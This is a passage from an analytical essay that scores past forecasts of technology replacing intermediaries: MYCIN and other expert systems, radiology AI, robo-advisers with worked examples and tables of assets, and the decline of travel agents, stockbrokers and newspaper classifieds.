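Getting the rules out of specialists was slow. Joel Shurkin's *The melding of artificial intelligence and medicine*, an article from the mid-1980s, describes weekly sessions in which Stanton Axline read from a patient's chart for an hour and a half while his colleague Stanley Cohen asked questions and decided on a treatment. Shortliffe, then a second-year medical student, and the computer scientists kept interrupting to ask why. They wrote the answers down as rules, Shortliffe added them to the program, and a week later everyone laughed at how it handled the same case. The specialists had simplified without noticing and left out obvious facts, such as that male patients are never pregnant.

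### What people forecast

William Schwartz, a professor of medicine at Tufts University, wrote *Medicine and the Computer* (1970) before MYCIN existed. He expected that by 2000 computers would augment doctors' intellectual work and in some cases largely replace it. He scored this forecast with two computer scientists, Patil and Szolovits, in *Artificial Intelligence in Medicine* (1987). They found that few programs, if any, were actively advising doctors, but still thought it possible that a range of programs would greatly assist doctors by 2000. They described the 1970 forecast as one about "a powerful extension of the physician's intellect" and did not mention replacement.

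Even the milder version of the forecast did not come true on time. Something like it is now happening, about 25 years late, with programs that learn from data instead of following rules dictated by experts. In a 2024 survey by the American Medical Association, two-thirds of doctors said they used AI at work, mostly for paperwork such as visit notes.

Edward Feigenbaum, a Stanford computer scientist who lent his name to two of the leading expert-system companies, was bolder. Shurkin's article describes a hypothetical doctor in the Sierra Nevada who can't treat a patient and gets a specialist's advice from his office computer. Feigenbaum believed such consultations would begin the real computer revolution. The developers of the medical programs were more cautious, and the Pittsburgh team behind one of the largest did not think their program could ever replace a physician.

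In law, Richard Susskind co-wrote a 1988 program that worked out whether a claim over hidden damage was too old to bring. In his book *The Future of Law* (1996), he predicted that legal service would shift from advising clients one at a time to providing information that many people could use. People can now find a lot of law online, but the number of American lawyers has also risen since 1996, from under a million to about 1.3 million.

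Business forecasts for expert systems grew more confident just before the technology disappointed. The Butler Cox Foundation (1983), a British research service for companies with large computer departments, told its members that expert systems would not revolutionise data processing within five years. Four years later, the Butler Cox Foundation (1987) called them a major step forward and warned that many organisations had a limited time in which to gain an advantage. The 1983 forecast was more accurate. Gill (1995), in *Early Expert-Systems*, reports that forecasters elsewhere had predicted a market of $4 billion, but the actual market was about a tenth of that size. A later survey of British organisations, *The use of expert systems in business transformation*, found very little use of the technology, often in routine roles.

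The market figure exaggerates the failure somewhat, because it leaves out systems that companies wrote for themselves. Software Memories' *AI memories*, an industry analyst's memoir, describes a man from United Airlines telling a small conference in 1984 that an in-house system for pricing flights was earning the airline over $100 million a year. The analyst assumed he had misspoken, though others in the room believed him. If he was right, one airline was gaining an amount equal to a quarter of the whole industry's sales each year.

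### Where the programs fell short

Some of the medical forecasts failed because the programs were not good enough. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits explain that a field as broad as internal medicine contains too much to write down as rules, and each new rule can interfere with old ones in ways its author did not foresee.

INTERNIST, the University of Pittsburgh program, instead compared a patient's symptoms and test results with stored profiles of diseases. It could not follow a disease as it developed, or recognise that an earlier treatment had changed the symptoms. In a 1982 test on 19 difficult published cases, it found 25 of the 43 correct diagnoses. The doctors who had treated the patients found 28, and the experts who discussed the cases found 35. Researchers then tried to give programs a model of how diseases cause symptoms, but these programs were too slow to be practical when they explored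 every case in detail.

The standard a program has to meet also depends on how much harm its mistakes cause. Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits noted that nearly all the successes of rule-based systems had come outside medicine, in jobs such as finding faults on telephone lines. A telephone company can tolerate a missed fault far more easily than a hospital can tolerate a missed case of meningitis.

### MYCIN against the Stanford faculty

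MYCIN had a narrow enough task to avoid most of these problems. *An Evaluation of MYCIN's Advice* (Yu, Fagan and colleagues, 1979) tested it on ten difficult meningitis cases from a county hospital. MYCIN, five Stanford specialists, a research fellow, a resident and a medical student each prescribed treatment from the same written summaries. Eight specialists from other institutions then judged these prescriptions, along with the treatment each patient had actually received, without knowing who had written them or that one prescriber was a computer. Each prescriber received 80 ratings, one from each judge for each case.

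| Prescriber | Acceptable ratings (of 80) | Share | Cases where most judges approved (of 10) | Cases where the drugs missed a treatable infection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MYCIN | 52 | 65% | 7 | 0 |
| Research fellow | 48 | 60% | 5 | 1 |
| Doctors who treated the patients | 46 | 57.5% | 7 | 0 |
| Five Stanford specialists (average) | 44.4 | 55.5% | 4.4 | 0.4 |
| Resident | 36 | 45% | 3 | 1 |
| Medical student | 24 | 30% | 1 | 3 |

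Later accounts often misreport the score. For example, the University of St Andrews' *Case Study* gives MYCIN 65 points out of a possible 80, which would be 81%.

The result supports the claim that MYCIN prescribed about as well as the specialists, but not that it was better. The best specialist got 50 acceptable ratings, two fewer than MYCIN. Yu and colleagues found a statistically significant difference among the ten prescribers, but the ten included a student who scored 30%. The judges also disagreed considerably with one another. In one case, four rejected MYCIN's penicillin because they wanted a second drug as well, while the other four had prescribed penicillin alone. The test also left out much of a doctor's work, because it began after someone had examined the patient and written everything down.

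The evaluation was still a fair test of MYCIN's advice, and few programs of the time had passed such a test. If ability had been enough, hospitals would probably have adopted MYCIN.

### Why no hospital used it

No doctor ever used MYCIN in routine care. The common explanation is legal risk. *The Doctor Program That Outperformed Doctors*, an online summary of MYCIN's history, says worries about liability and trust kept it out of clinics.

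Its builders, Buchanan and Shortliffe, gave a different account in *Human Engineering of Medical Expert Systems*, another chapter of their 1984 book. They wrote that they never tried the program on the wards, because they knew doctors would find it unacceptable for "mundane reasons". Most doctors were satisfied with how they already chose antibiotics, even though studies showed that they often chose badly. Doctors who did want advice could telephone a specialist more easily than they could use the program, which required them to find a free terminal, log on and type answers to 50 or 60 questions. Many of the answers were laboratory results already stored on another computer in the same building. When the machine was busy, a consultation could take between 30 minutes and an hour.

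MYCIN also had problems with money and staff. Medical funders wanted a finished product and other funders wanted research on AI, so after three years only the AI work had support. Two of the infectious-disease specialists were leaving Stanford. The computer scientists had found flaws in the design and preferred to start something new. Work on MYCIN's medical knowledge stopped in 1978, and within five years new antibiotics had made its advice out of date.

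This list omits liability, which Buchanan and Shortliffe mention elsewhere as one reason why a program must explain itself, since a doctor who prescribes a drug without understanding why may be negligent. Yu and colleagues listed legal questions among those still unanswered. In *An Analysis of Physicians' Attitudes*, Teach and Shortliffe (1981) asked 146 doctors what they expected from such programs, on a scale from −2 (likely) to +2 (unlikely). Serious legal and ethical problems, such as malpractice, scored 0.32, or slightly unlikely. The doctors worried more that the programs would increase government control and that patients would blame the programs for errors. They thought it fairly unlikely that specialists would be needed less (0.99), which has proved a better forecast than Feigenbaum's. But 85 of the 146 had signed up for a course on medical computing, so the group was probably friendlier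 to computers than most doctors.

Better evidence comes from ONCOCIN, a program for advising on chemotherapy that the same group built next. Cancer doctors at Stanford began using it in May 1981. They already had to fill in a form for each patient, and the group designed ONCOCIN to put that form on a screen, so a session took five to seven minutes and replaced existing work. The doctor could change or reject the program's plan. The hospital and the malpractice law were the same as for MYCIN, so the law alone did not keep such programs out. However, this evidence comes from only one clinic, whose doctors had helped to build the system.

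Liability therefore probably did not stop MYCIN. It might have stopped a company from selling MYCIN to every hospital in the country, but nobody got that far. Hyman's *Liability and risk management for defective expert systems* still treated lawsuits as a future possibility. Liability could also encourage doctors to use such systems. Taylor, a family doctor, wrote in a 1990 editorial, *The Computer and Clinical Decision-Support Systems in Primary Care*, that the growing risk of malpractice suits was one reason doctors needed better access to current knowledge.

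The builders' account has a weakness too. Interweave Consulting's *real doctoring more about perception* (2017) quotes the objection that hospitals solved the data-entry problem long ago, since software can now read patient records automatically. If typing was the obstacle, systems like MYCIN should have spread once it was no longer needed. In a sense they did, because hospital record systems now apply many simple rules, such as warnings about drug interactions. But a 2006 review found that doctors overrode between 49% and 96% of drug-safety alerts. That fits the builders' other explanation, that doctors did not feel they needed the advice, a problem that cheaper integration does not solve.

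### Oracles and tools

In a 1990 editorial, Randolph Miller and Fred Masarie, who had worked on INTERNIST, criticized what they called the "Greek oracle" model, in which a doctor enters the patient's details, waits, and receives a diagnosis. They argued that the doctor has met the patient and always knows more than anyone can type in, and that a program that takes over the whole problem wastes that knowledge. They wanted the doctor to stay in charge and use the program for whatever part was causing trouble, such as finding diseases that could explain two odd symptoms together. Their own program, Quick Medical Reference, turned INTERNIST's database into a tool of this kind.

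Schwartz, Patil and Szolovits also pointed out that a program can check a doctor's plan far more easily than it can produce one. ONCOCIN's builders tried a version that commented only when the doctor's plan was clearly worse than its own. A 1994 test of four diagnostic programs on 105 difficult cases, by Eta Berner and colleagues, also supports the argument. The correct diagnosis appeared in the programs' lists only 52% to 71% of the time, so it would be dangerous for doctors to simply follow them. But each program also suggested, on average, about two relevant diagnoses per case that the experts had not thought of, which is useful to a doctor who can ignore the rest.

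Miller and Masarie were promoting their own approach, however, and it did not reliably succeed. Their program, Quick Medical Reference, left the market in the early 2000s. PUFF, a program based on MYCIN's software, went into regular use at a San Francisco hospital, where it interpreted breathing tests and, like an oracle, produced a finished answer. It handled one kind of test and took its data straight from the instruments, so nobody had to type them in. A program that gives complete answers can evidently succeed if the task is small and the data are collected automatically. Miller and Masarie's argument is strongest for open-ended problems, where the patient's full story matters.

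### The systems that lasted

Gill's study followed commercial systems rather than famous research projects. He took an important subset of the applications in a 1987 catalogue and asked by telephone what had become of each by 1992. About a third were still thriving, while most had fallen into disuse or been abandoned. Assuming a steady rate, about a fifth of the remaining systems were lost each year.

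Most of the abandoned systems had not missed their technical or economic targets. Gill found that the main causes were managerial:

- users did not accept the system;
- the developers left;
- nobody managed the change from building it to maintaining it;
- the company's priorities moved elsewhere.

This is good evidence that companies can abandon useful systems, but Gill had no comparison group of ordinary business software, which companies also abandon. Managerial and technical causes are also hard to separate. The Software Memories analyst blames the industry's failure partly on how hard it was to debug and maintain a large set of rules. When the only person who understands 800 rules resigns, a manager sees a staffing problem, but a technology that needed less upkeep would have stayed in use.

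XCON survived because its owner, Digital Equipment Corporation, kept paying for that upkeep. Digital sold computers to order, each with about 90 components that had to fit together, and customers paid only once the machine worked. XCON checked each order and added missing parts. *Expert Systems* (Bobrow, Mittal and Stefik, 1986) reports that XCON grew from about 750 rules to 3,500, took more than 50 person-years of work and was nearly cancelled three times, partly because managers expected an "expert" not to make mistakes. By 1986 it was handling over 97% of orders for Digital's VAX-11 computers. In 1989, Digital estimated that XCON and related programs saved it more than $40 million a year.

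A former insider was less flattering, writing in a comment on the Software Memories page that new rules often sent XCON into endless loops and that ordinary code did some of the hardest work. Both accounts can be true, because Digital kept a team to sort and fix XCON's errors, and the savings made that worthwhile.

XCON also raised fewer problems of trust and liability than a medical program would. When it left a cable out of an order, Digital sent the cable at its own expense. Digital gained from the system, paid for its errors and could correct them, so no outsider needed recourse. The technical editors who had configured orders by hand kept their jobs and spent more time on unusual orders.

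Lending had similar advantages, because a lender can accept some bad decisions if its loans make money overall. American Express used an expert system to support credit decisions, and in the early 1990s the mortgage lender Countrywide built one to assess loan applications. In 1995 Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, the two companies that buy most ordinary American mortgages from lenders, introduced automated underwriting. Their programs combined written rules with statistics from past loans, so a lender could find out within minutes whether a loan qualified. The programs took over much of the checking that underwriters had done by hand. Fannie Mae also offered a version to mortgage brokers, so automating the work of one intermediary helped another give customers quick answers.

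For the couple buying a house, this was unbundling. A program did most of the checking, but they still borrowed from a lender, which had to disclose the terms and provide the money. They probably never heard the term "expert system". Software firms had begun to sell the same technology as "rules engines", and Neuron Data, one of the later expert-system companies, eventually became part of Fair Isaac, the credit-scoring firm. Scoring the old forecasts by looking for products called expert systems will therefore undercount what survived.

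### The radiologist forecast

In November 2016 the neural-network pioneer Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto, "People should stop training radiologists now." He thought it was obvious that within five years, or perhaps ten, deep learning would do better than radiologists, the doctors who interpret scans. Deep-learning programs learn from examples, so his forecast did not depend on overcoming the difficulty of writing rules.

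Radiologists' jobs did not disappear. In 2025 American hospitals offered a record 1,208 training places in diagnostic radiology, and radiologists earned about $520,000 a year on average. The Mayo Clinic employed more than 400 radiologists, 55% more than in 2016. Britain's Royal College of Radiologists estimated that in 2024 the country had 29% fewer radiologists than it needed. Hinton said in 2025 that he had spoken too broadly and had meant only image analysis, and that he had been wrong about the timing but not the direction.

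At the five-year mark, the technology was not ready. Most programs looked for one kind of abnormality, and many did worse on scans from hospitals that had not supplied their training data. That is a weaker explanation now. In a Swedish trial with more than 100,000 women, reading mammograms with AI support took 44% less work and found more cancers than the usual reading by two people. Demand for radiologists stayed high anyway, because hospitals were ordering more scans and reading them is only part of the job. A study at hospitals in Vancouver found that radiologists spent a little over a third of their time interpreting images, and the rest on work such as procedures, teaching and talking to other doctors. Licensing rules also keep a doctor responsible for most readings.

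A medical student who chose radiology in 2016 despite Hinton's forecast would have qualified in the early 2020s, during a shortage. These figures are less reassuring for a student who makes the same choice in 2026 and will qualify in the early 2030s, because they show how hospitals responded to programs that could do part of a radiologist's work. They are weak evidence of what hospitals would do with a program that could do nearly all of it.

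## Scoring the robo-adviser forecasts

Robo-advisers avoided most of the problems that kept MYCIN from being used in hospitals. Choosing a sensible mix of investments takes much less knowledge than treating meningitis, and a customer can sign up at home in a few minutes. Betterment and Wealthfront, the best-known American start-ups, launched in 2010 and 2011, and millions of people have since used them or their rivals. Even so, human financial advisers manage far more money today than they did when those services launched.

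### How a robo-adviser works

Suppose that Maya, who is 30, has $20,000 to invest for retirement.

1. She answers a questionnaire about her age, her goals and how she would react to losing money. Arnott, Lucas, Culloton and colleagues (2023), in *2023 Robo-Advisor Landscape*, found that some services ask only a handful of questions, while Schwab's asks more than a dozen.
2. The program turns her answers into a risk score. Maya won't need the money for decades, so she scores high and gets a portfolio of 80% shares and 20% bonds.
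3. It buys a few index funds, which cheaply hold a whole market instead of trying to pick winners. Maya now has $16,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds.
4. It rebalances when the mix drifts. If shares rise by half and bonds stay flat, shares make up 86% of her $28,000, so the program moves $1,600 from shares to bonds.
5. Some services also sell at a loss to reduce tax. If a fund that cost Maya $3,000 falls to $2,500, the program sells it and buys a similar one. She can set the $500 loss against other gains, which saves her $75 at a 15% tax rate. Much of this is only a delay, because the new fund's lower purchase price means more tax when she finally sells it.

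The questionnaire is the weakest step. *Robo-advising* (2019) points out that people feel the emotional effect of a loss only when they have one, so the answers they give beforehand may be wrong. If Maya panics in a crash and sells everything, the other steps will not have helped her much.

### The forecasts of assets

In 2015 the consultancy A.T. Kearney predicted that robo-advisers would manage 5.6% of Americans' investable assets by 2020, according to Euromoney's *Fintech*. KPMG (2016) reproduced A.T. Kearney's year-by-year forecast, which ended at $2.2 trillion. About half would come from existing investments and half from money people had not yet invested. InvestmentNews' *2,500% asset growth projected for robo-advice platforms* (2015) reported that the research firm Cerulli Associates expected much less, $489 billion.

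Backend Benchmarking's *The Robo Report* (2022) put the total at about $785 billion at the end of 2020. But $395 billion of that was in employers' retirement plans, where a provider manages workers' savings automatically. Another $212 billion was in Vanguard Personal Advisor Services, a hybrid whose customers can talk to a human adviser. Personal Capital, a smaller hybrid, had $16.5 billion, according to InvestmentNews' *Top 5 largest robo-advisers by AUM* (2021). The table shows each forecast divided by the outcome under four definitions, so a perfect forecast would score 1.

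| What counts as a robo-adviser | Assets, end of 2020 | A.T. Kearney | Cerulli |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everything, including employers' plans | $785 billion | 2.8 | 0.6 |
| Everything except employers' plans | $390 billion | 5.6 | 1.3 |
| The same, without the two hybrids | About $160 billion | 14 | 3.1 |
| Independent start-ups, including Personal Capital | $77 billion | 29 | 6.4 |

A.T. Kearney's forecast was far too high under every definition, while Cerulli's ranged from too low to six times too high, depending on the definition. Cerulli's own definition doesn't settle which row applies. It included Vanguard and allowed some human contact, which fits the second row, but it also required a low minimum balance or none, and Vanguard's hybrid required $50,000. Cerulli's starting figure for the whole market was $18.7 billion, although Vanguard's hybrid alone had $21 billion that year, according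 to ThinkAdvisor's *5 Predictions About the Future of Robo-Advisors*, so Cerulli seems to have left the hybrid out of that figure. If the forecast left it out too, it was nearly three times too high.

A.T. Kearney's forecast was wrong early on. It projected that robo-advisers would manage $300 billion in 2016, but S&P Global estimated that they managed roughly $100 billion that year. The forecast drew on a survey of 4,000 consumers, about a third of whom said they might use a robo-adviser. InvestmentNews' *Pandemic fuels rapid growth for robo-advisers* (2021) cites a 2020 survey in which only 8% of households had money with one. This suggests that the number of people who say they might use a service is a poor guide to how many will.

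The research firm Aite Group repeatedly overestimated how much money robo-advisers would manage. In 2017 it expected the services of four large firms to manage more than $400 billion by the end of 2018, according to Financial Planning's *Vanguard, Charles Schwab and Fidelity will reign over robo advisors*. Aite later counted $257 billion in the whole market at that date. In its *U.S. Digital Investment Management Market Monitor, Q2 2019* (2019), Aite admitted that the hype had been "a bit inflated", then forecast $1.26 trillion by 2023.

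Morningstar's *2025 Robo-Advisor Report* (2025) puts robo-adviser assets, including hybrids, at $634 billion to $754 billion for 2024. That is about 2% of the $36.8 trillion held by investors with between $100,000 and $5 million. Hybrids have become difficult to exclude because almost every service now offers some contact with a person. Wealthfront, which has no human advisers, managed about $48 billion in investment accounts in spring 2026. American households had over $102 trillion in financial assets at the end of 2025, according to ThinkAdvisor's *How advisors can tap the 25t mass affluent market* (2026), so Wealthfront's share was about 0.05%.

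### The forecast that human advisers would lose out

A forecast of robo-advisers' assets doesn't predict how many clients human advisers will lose, because some robo-adviser customers may never have had a human adviser. A.T. Kearney separately forecast that robo-advisers would reduce traditional advisers' revenue in 2020 by $8–12 billion, or by as much as $90 billion if a price war broke out.

This loss, like the banks' forecast savings from blockchain, is hard to measure exactly, but $90 billion should have left some trace in the figures below. The number of advisers comes from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics, and the asset figures come from Roame's *United States of America Wealth Management (& WealthTech) Key Trends* (2026).

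| Measure | Around 2015 | Latest |
|---|---|---|
| Personal financial advisers in the US | 249,000 (2014) | 326,000 (2024) |
| Assets at US wealth-management firms | $17.5 trillion | $58.1 trillion (2025) |
| Net new money going to independent advisers each year | $104 billion | $405 billion (2025) |
| Typical fee, as a share of assets | About 1% | About 1% |

The second row overstates the advisers' success because it includes brokers whose customers choose their own investments, and Roame attributes about three-fifths of the growth since 2016 to rising markets. The third row is better evidence because it excludes gains on money clients had already invested. It shows that clients were still handing independent advisers more money each year, a decade after a much cheaper alternative became available. The forecast that robo-advisers would replace human advisers failed much more clearly than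 the forecast of robo-advisers' assets.

Some forecasters did better. In a 2015 paper summarised by ThinkAdvisor, the investment bank Silver Lane Advisors correctly predicted that large firms would overtake the start-ups and that fees would fall mainly at the cheaper end of the market. Aite also expected established firms to win, but it forecast that they would have 93% of the market by 2021. At the end of 2020 they had about 80%, excluding employers' plans.

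Even if A.T. Kearney's forecast had been right, investors would only have switched from one intermediary to another, because a robo-adviser also gives advice, executes trades and owes legal duties to its customers.

### Why a $20,000 account rarely pays

Morningstar found that the median robo-adviser charged 0.25% a year, so Maya's $20,000 would bring in $50 a year. Estimates from the mid-2010s put the cost of winning a customer at roughly $300 to $1,000, much of it for advertising. Maya would have to stay six to twenty years to repay that, before the company paid for any software or staff. If a tenth of customers leave each year, the average customer stays ten years and pays $500 in total. The company can therefore make money if winning a customer costs $300, but not if it costs $1,000.

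Many accounts were much smaller than Maya's. Acorns, an app that invests people's spare change, had an average balance of $177 in 2017. A 0.25% fee on that would be 44 cents a year. Acorns instead charges a flat subscription, now at least $3 a month. Morningstar calculates that this is 2.53% of the average Acorns account, a higher percentage than most human advisers charge. In 2017, Aite forecast that robo-advisers would have 17 million clients by 2021, with Acorns supplying over half of the growth, but such clients bring very little money.

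Established firms had a large advantage because they already had customers. When Schwab launched its robo-adviser in 2015, it attracted 33,000 accounts in less than three months. Silver Lane estimated that Betterment took more than four years to reach that number. Vanguard cut the minimum balance for its advice service from $500,000 to $50,000 and its fee from 0.70% to 0.30%, and $10 billion of new money came in.

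Many other large firms failed to make the service work, even when they bought a start-up that had already built the software:

| Firm | What it did | How it ended |
|---|---|---|
| Northwestern Mutual | Bought LearnVest in 2015 | Closed it three years later |
| BlackRock | Bought FutureAdvisor in 2015 | Sold its consumer business in 2023 |
| Principal | Bought RobustWealth in 2018 | Closed it in 2021 |
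| UBS | Agreed to buy Wealthfront in January 2022 | Called off the deal that September |
| J.P. Morgan | Ran its own robo-adviser | Closed it in late 2023 |
| Goldman Sachs | Launched Marcus Invest in 2021 | Betterment took over the platform in 2024 |

These firms rarely published financial results for their robo-advisers, so outsiders have to infer why they gave up on them. The most likely common reason is that customers' accounts were small. A client with $1 million who pays a human adviser 1% a year brings in $10,000, as much as 200 customers like Maya, so a bank's managers will give that client more attention. Arnott and colleagues report that Merrill Lynch and Morgan Stanley preferred to send people to their human advisers, and that a new chief executive at UBS wanted to focus on rich clients.

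Hybrid services are another response to the same problem. Betterment charges 0.65% for its premium service, which includes access to financial planners and requires at least $100,000. The smallest such account brings in $650 a year, thirteen times as much as Maya's. *Striking the balance*, Dunham's 2018 article for KPMG, explains why better-off customers want human advice. As people grow older and richer, they face matters such as divorce, inheritance and ageing parents, which a questionnaire about risk doesn't cover. So the customers who would be most profitable for a robo-adviser are also the most likely to want a human adviser.

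Wealthfront has survived without human advisers partly by earning money from sources other than fees on investment accounts. Insider Monkey's *Wealthfront (WLTH) Tops $100 Billion in Platform Assets* reports revenue of $91.9 million for one quarter of 2026. A fee of 0.25% on the $48 billion in its investment accounts would bring in only about $30 million a quarter. Much of the rest comes from cash that customers keep with Wealthfront.

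AI agents may avoid part of this problem. A company whose AI app people already use for other things is more like Vanguard than Betterment in that it doesn't have to pay hundreds of dollars to find each investor.

### What regulators did

Licensing explains little of this history. American robo-advisers could register as investment advisers under the same 1940 law as human advisers, so they didn't have to wait for a new kind of licence. They had been open to the public for more than six years when staff at the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the US markets regulator, published guidance in 2017 on how they should explain their methods and design their questionnaires.

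The SEC later penalised Schwab and Betterment for misleading robo-adviser customers, though both services stayed open. Schwab advertised its service as free of advisory fees but kept part of each portfolio in cash, on which its own bank earned interest. Backend Benchmarking estimated that over six years this cost customers $531 million more than an ordinary 0.30% fee would have. The SEC penalised Schwab in 2022 for failing to disclose the arrangement properly, and in 2023 it fined Betterment for misstating how often its program looked for tax losses.

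Regulators allowed robo-advisers early, but human advisers kept their business. This suggests that removing a legal barrier is not enough for a technology to replace intermediaries, although it can't show whether a legal barrier would stop a technology that customers wanted more.

### Who gained

Robo-advisers helped many investors even though they did not replace traditional advisers. Backend Benchmarking notes that traditional advisers often require at least $250,000, so Maya probably couldn't have hired one. Fidelity now manages accounts of up to $25,000 without charging an advisory fee, and Merrill cut its minimum from $5,000 to $1,000 in 2021. *Robo Advice Report 2020* (2021), from the European consumer group Better Finance, also credits robo-advisers with much lower fees and minimums, but notes that they grew less than expected. Robo-advisers were not the only cause of these changes,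 because cheap index funds had been spreading for years.

In 2015 Wealthfront lowered its minimum balance from $5,000 to $500, which created something close to an experiment. In a 2024 paper, the economists Michael Reher and Stanislav Sokolinski found that more middle-class investors joined afterwards, but not more of the poorest, who presumably had little to invest.

In *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-Advising* (2019), Francesco D'Acunto, Nagpurnanand Prabhala and Alberto Rossi examined how robo-advice changes behaviour. An Indian brokerage gave its clients a program that proposed a better-balanced portfolio of shares, which they could buy with a click. Its human advisers telephoned clients to promote the program, so the economists could compare clients who answered with those who didn't.

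The program's effect depended on how many stocks clients already owned. Those with fewer than five diversified more, and their portfolios became less volatile and performed better. Those with more than ten gained little diversification and traded more, without clearly earning more. Both groups became less prone to common errors, such as selling stocks that had risen while keeping those that had fallen. The program gave advice on individual stocks and let clients ignore it, so the results may not apply fully to American services that manage a client's whole portfolio.

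Rossi and Stephen Utkus, who had worked at Vanguard, studied American investors who had managed their own money before joining a large hybrid service. In their 2024 paper, they found that the service moved these customers out of individual shares and expensive funds and into index funds, bonds and foreign markets. In an earlier version, they found the biggest gains among people who had little experience, held a lot of cash or traded often. The customers had all chosen to join, so other investors might gain less. The study also can't separate the software's effect from that of the service's human advisers.

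### What clients pay human advisers for

It is odd that so many people still pay 1% if a program can build a good portfolio for a quarter of the price. Nicola Gennaioli, Andrei Shleifer and Robert Vishny offered an explanation in *Money Doctors* (2015), comparing financial advisers to doctors, whom patients visit partly for reassurance. In their theory, clients are too nervous to take risks alone, and a trusted adviser makes the same risk feel smaller.

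A simplified version of their model shows how this can justify a fee. Let *x* be the share of a client's savings in shares, *R* the extra return she expects from shares over cash, *f* the adviser's fee on the money in shares, *σ²* the riskiness of shares and *a* how much risk worries her. She chooses *x* to maximise:

*x(R − f) − ½aσ²x²*

The best fraction of her savings to put in shares is *x = (R − f)/(aσ²)*. Suppose *R* is 5% and she would put 40% in shares if she invested alone and paid no fee. Her expected gain over cash is then 2% a year (40% of 5%). If an adviser who charges 1% halves her worry, *a*, she puts 64% in shares and expects to gain 2.56% after the fee (64% of 4%). She expects to earn more because she dares to take more risk, not because the adviser picked better shares. She would accept any fee up to about 1.5%.

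If she instead uses a robo-adviser that charges 0.25% but doesn't make her less nervous, she puts 38% in shares and expects to gain 1.8%, less than she would investing alone. The model understates the value of robo-advisers because it leaves out diversification and the time they save. But it shows how a service with a much lower fee can still do worse than a human adviser.

The theory fits several findings about real advisers. In a 2017 study of Canadian households, Stephen Foerster, Juhani Linnainmaa and colleagues found that advisers led clients to take more risk but did surprisingly little to tailor their portfolios. A program could have produced most of those portfolios, so the clients were probably paying for something else as well. In a survey by Rossi and Utkus, people with human advisers valued peace of mind and handing over decisions, and their main objection to switching to a robo-adviser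 was losing access to an expert's opinion.

Cathy Yang, Kevin Bauer and colleagues tested the effect of a human adviser more directly in a field experiment at a European savings bank. Customers received investment advice either from an AI alone or from an AI and a banker who had the final say. They followed the advice more closely when a banker was involved, especially for riskier investments. This was apparently not because they thought the banker had improved the advice, a finding close to what the money doctors theory predicts.

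The experiments in *Formal verification for robo-advisors* (2025), however, found no general preference for a human adviser, although participants thought the human slightly more dependable. The paper suggests that people might prefer a human more strongly when they invest their own money. The Globe and Mail's *Waiting for the robo-revolution* (2020) offers a simpler explanation, that growth was disappointing because the young people robo-advisers targeted did not yet have much money. This would also explain the small accounts, and it implies that some of the growth may only be delayed.

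*AI financial advice lifts demand for human advisors, says Vanguard* (Almazora, 2026) reports research suggesting that investors who use chatbots value human advisers more. Vanguard sells human advice, so it has an interest in that conclusion. A typical robo-adviser of 2015 asked its questions once and then sent statements, whereas an AI agent can talk to Maya whenever the market falls. If it can calm her as well as a person can, then under the money doctors theory she has much less reason to pay a human adviser 1%.

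## Comparing the failures with intermediaries that did lose business

A licence does not always protect an intermediary. Stockbrokers need licences, yet in about twenty years the price they charged for an ordinary share trade fell from more than $100 to nothing. Someone who studied only blockchains, expert systems and robo-advisers might conclude otherwise, because the builders of all three challenged regulated businesses that mostly kept their customers.

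A feature that the failed forecasts share helps predict survival only if it is less common where the forecast came true. Suppose nine in ten intermediaries that survived a new technology needed a licence. If nine in ten of those that lost their business also needed one, knowing that an intermediary needs a licence doesn't help predict whether it will survive. If only three in ten did, knowing this triples the odds that it will survive. Telling these cases apart requires data on the intermediaries that lost their business as well as on the survivors.

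Travel agents, stockbrokers and newspaper classifieds are the usual American examples of intermediaries that lost business. Choosing them introduces its own bias, because people remember dramatic losses more readily than slow declines.

### Travel agents

In the early 1990s, US airlines paid travel agents about 10% of the price of each ticket, and agents sold most tickets. In February 1995 Delta capped the commission at $50 for a domestic round trip, and other large airlines soon followed. They kept cutting commissions until 2002, when they stopped paying a basic commission. The audit office of the US Congress reported that airlines had saved as much as $4.3 billion since 1995 (GAO 1999). About 40% of agencies had begun charging customers $10 to $50 to process a ticket. Travellers who had thought agents were free now saw a fee, just as websites were letting them book without paying one.

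Online booking can't have caused the first cut, because Expedia and Travelocity launched only in 1996. It made the later cuts safer, because an airline with its own website had less to fear from the kind of retaliation that had deterred Air France.

*What the Decline of Travel Agents Could Mean*, a personal blog post by Eldred, quotes official counts of 111,130 travel agents at the start of the dot-com bubble and 68,680 in 2016, a fall of 38%. Fortune (2016) reported a fall of about half since 2000, so the size of the decline seems to depend on the starting year. The Bureau of Labor Statistics counted 61,500 travel agent jobs in 2025 and expects almost no change by 2035.

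These figures overstate how far people stopped using intermediaries. According to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, the industry's output fell only 0.4% in 2002, but its working hours fell 13.2%. Internet-only agencies were gaining customers, and they needed fewer staff, partly because they had no local offices. Some travellers bypassed agents and booked directly with airlines, but others switched to Expedia or Booking, which are travel agents with different costs. Some older firms gained too. GAO's *Airline Ticketing* (2003) found that the changes had apparently benefited very large agencies as well as consumers who used the internet.

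### Stockbrokers and newspapers

The New York Stock Exchange fixed its members' minimum commissions until May 1975, when regulators ended the practice. Discount brokers such as Charles Schwab could then undercut full-service brokers, who also gave advice. The web made discount broking even cheaper. In the late 1990s a full-service broker could charge well over $100 for a trade that cost about $30 on Schwab's website. Merrill Lynch, the best-known full-service firm, began offering online trades for $29.95 in 1999. In October 2019 Schwab cut its price from $4.95 to zero, and its main rivals matched it within days.

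Investors still need a broker to place the trade and hold the shares, so the discount brokers are intermediaries too. Schwab expected free trading to cost it only 3–4% of its revenue, because by then it earned most of its money from customers' cash and from fees on their investments. Many full-service brokers switched from charging per trade to charging a percentage of clients' assets, and became the financial advisers whom robo-advisers later failed to replace.

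Newspapers did worse, with American papers' revenue from classified advertising falling from $19.6 billion in 2000 to $4.6 billion in 2012. Craigslist ran most advertisements free, while specialist sites took the lucrative listings for jobs, cars and houses. The economists Robert Seamans and Feng Zhu estimated that Craigslist alone saved advertisers $5 billion between 2000 and 2007. The 2008 recession explains part of the decline, but revenue did not recover with the economy. A newspaper's classified page handled only search, one of the eight kinds of work in a house purchase. It did not inspect used cars or refund buyers, so websites that matched buyers with sellers replaced the whole service.

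### Estate agents

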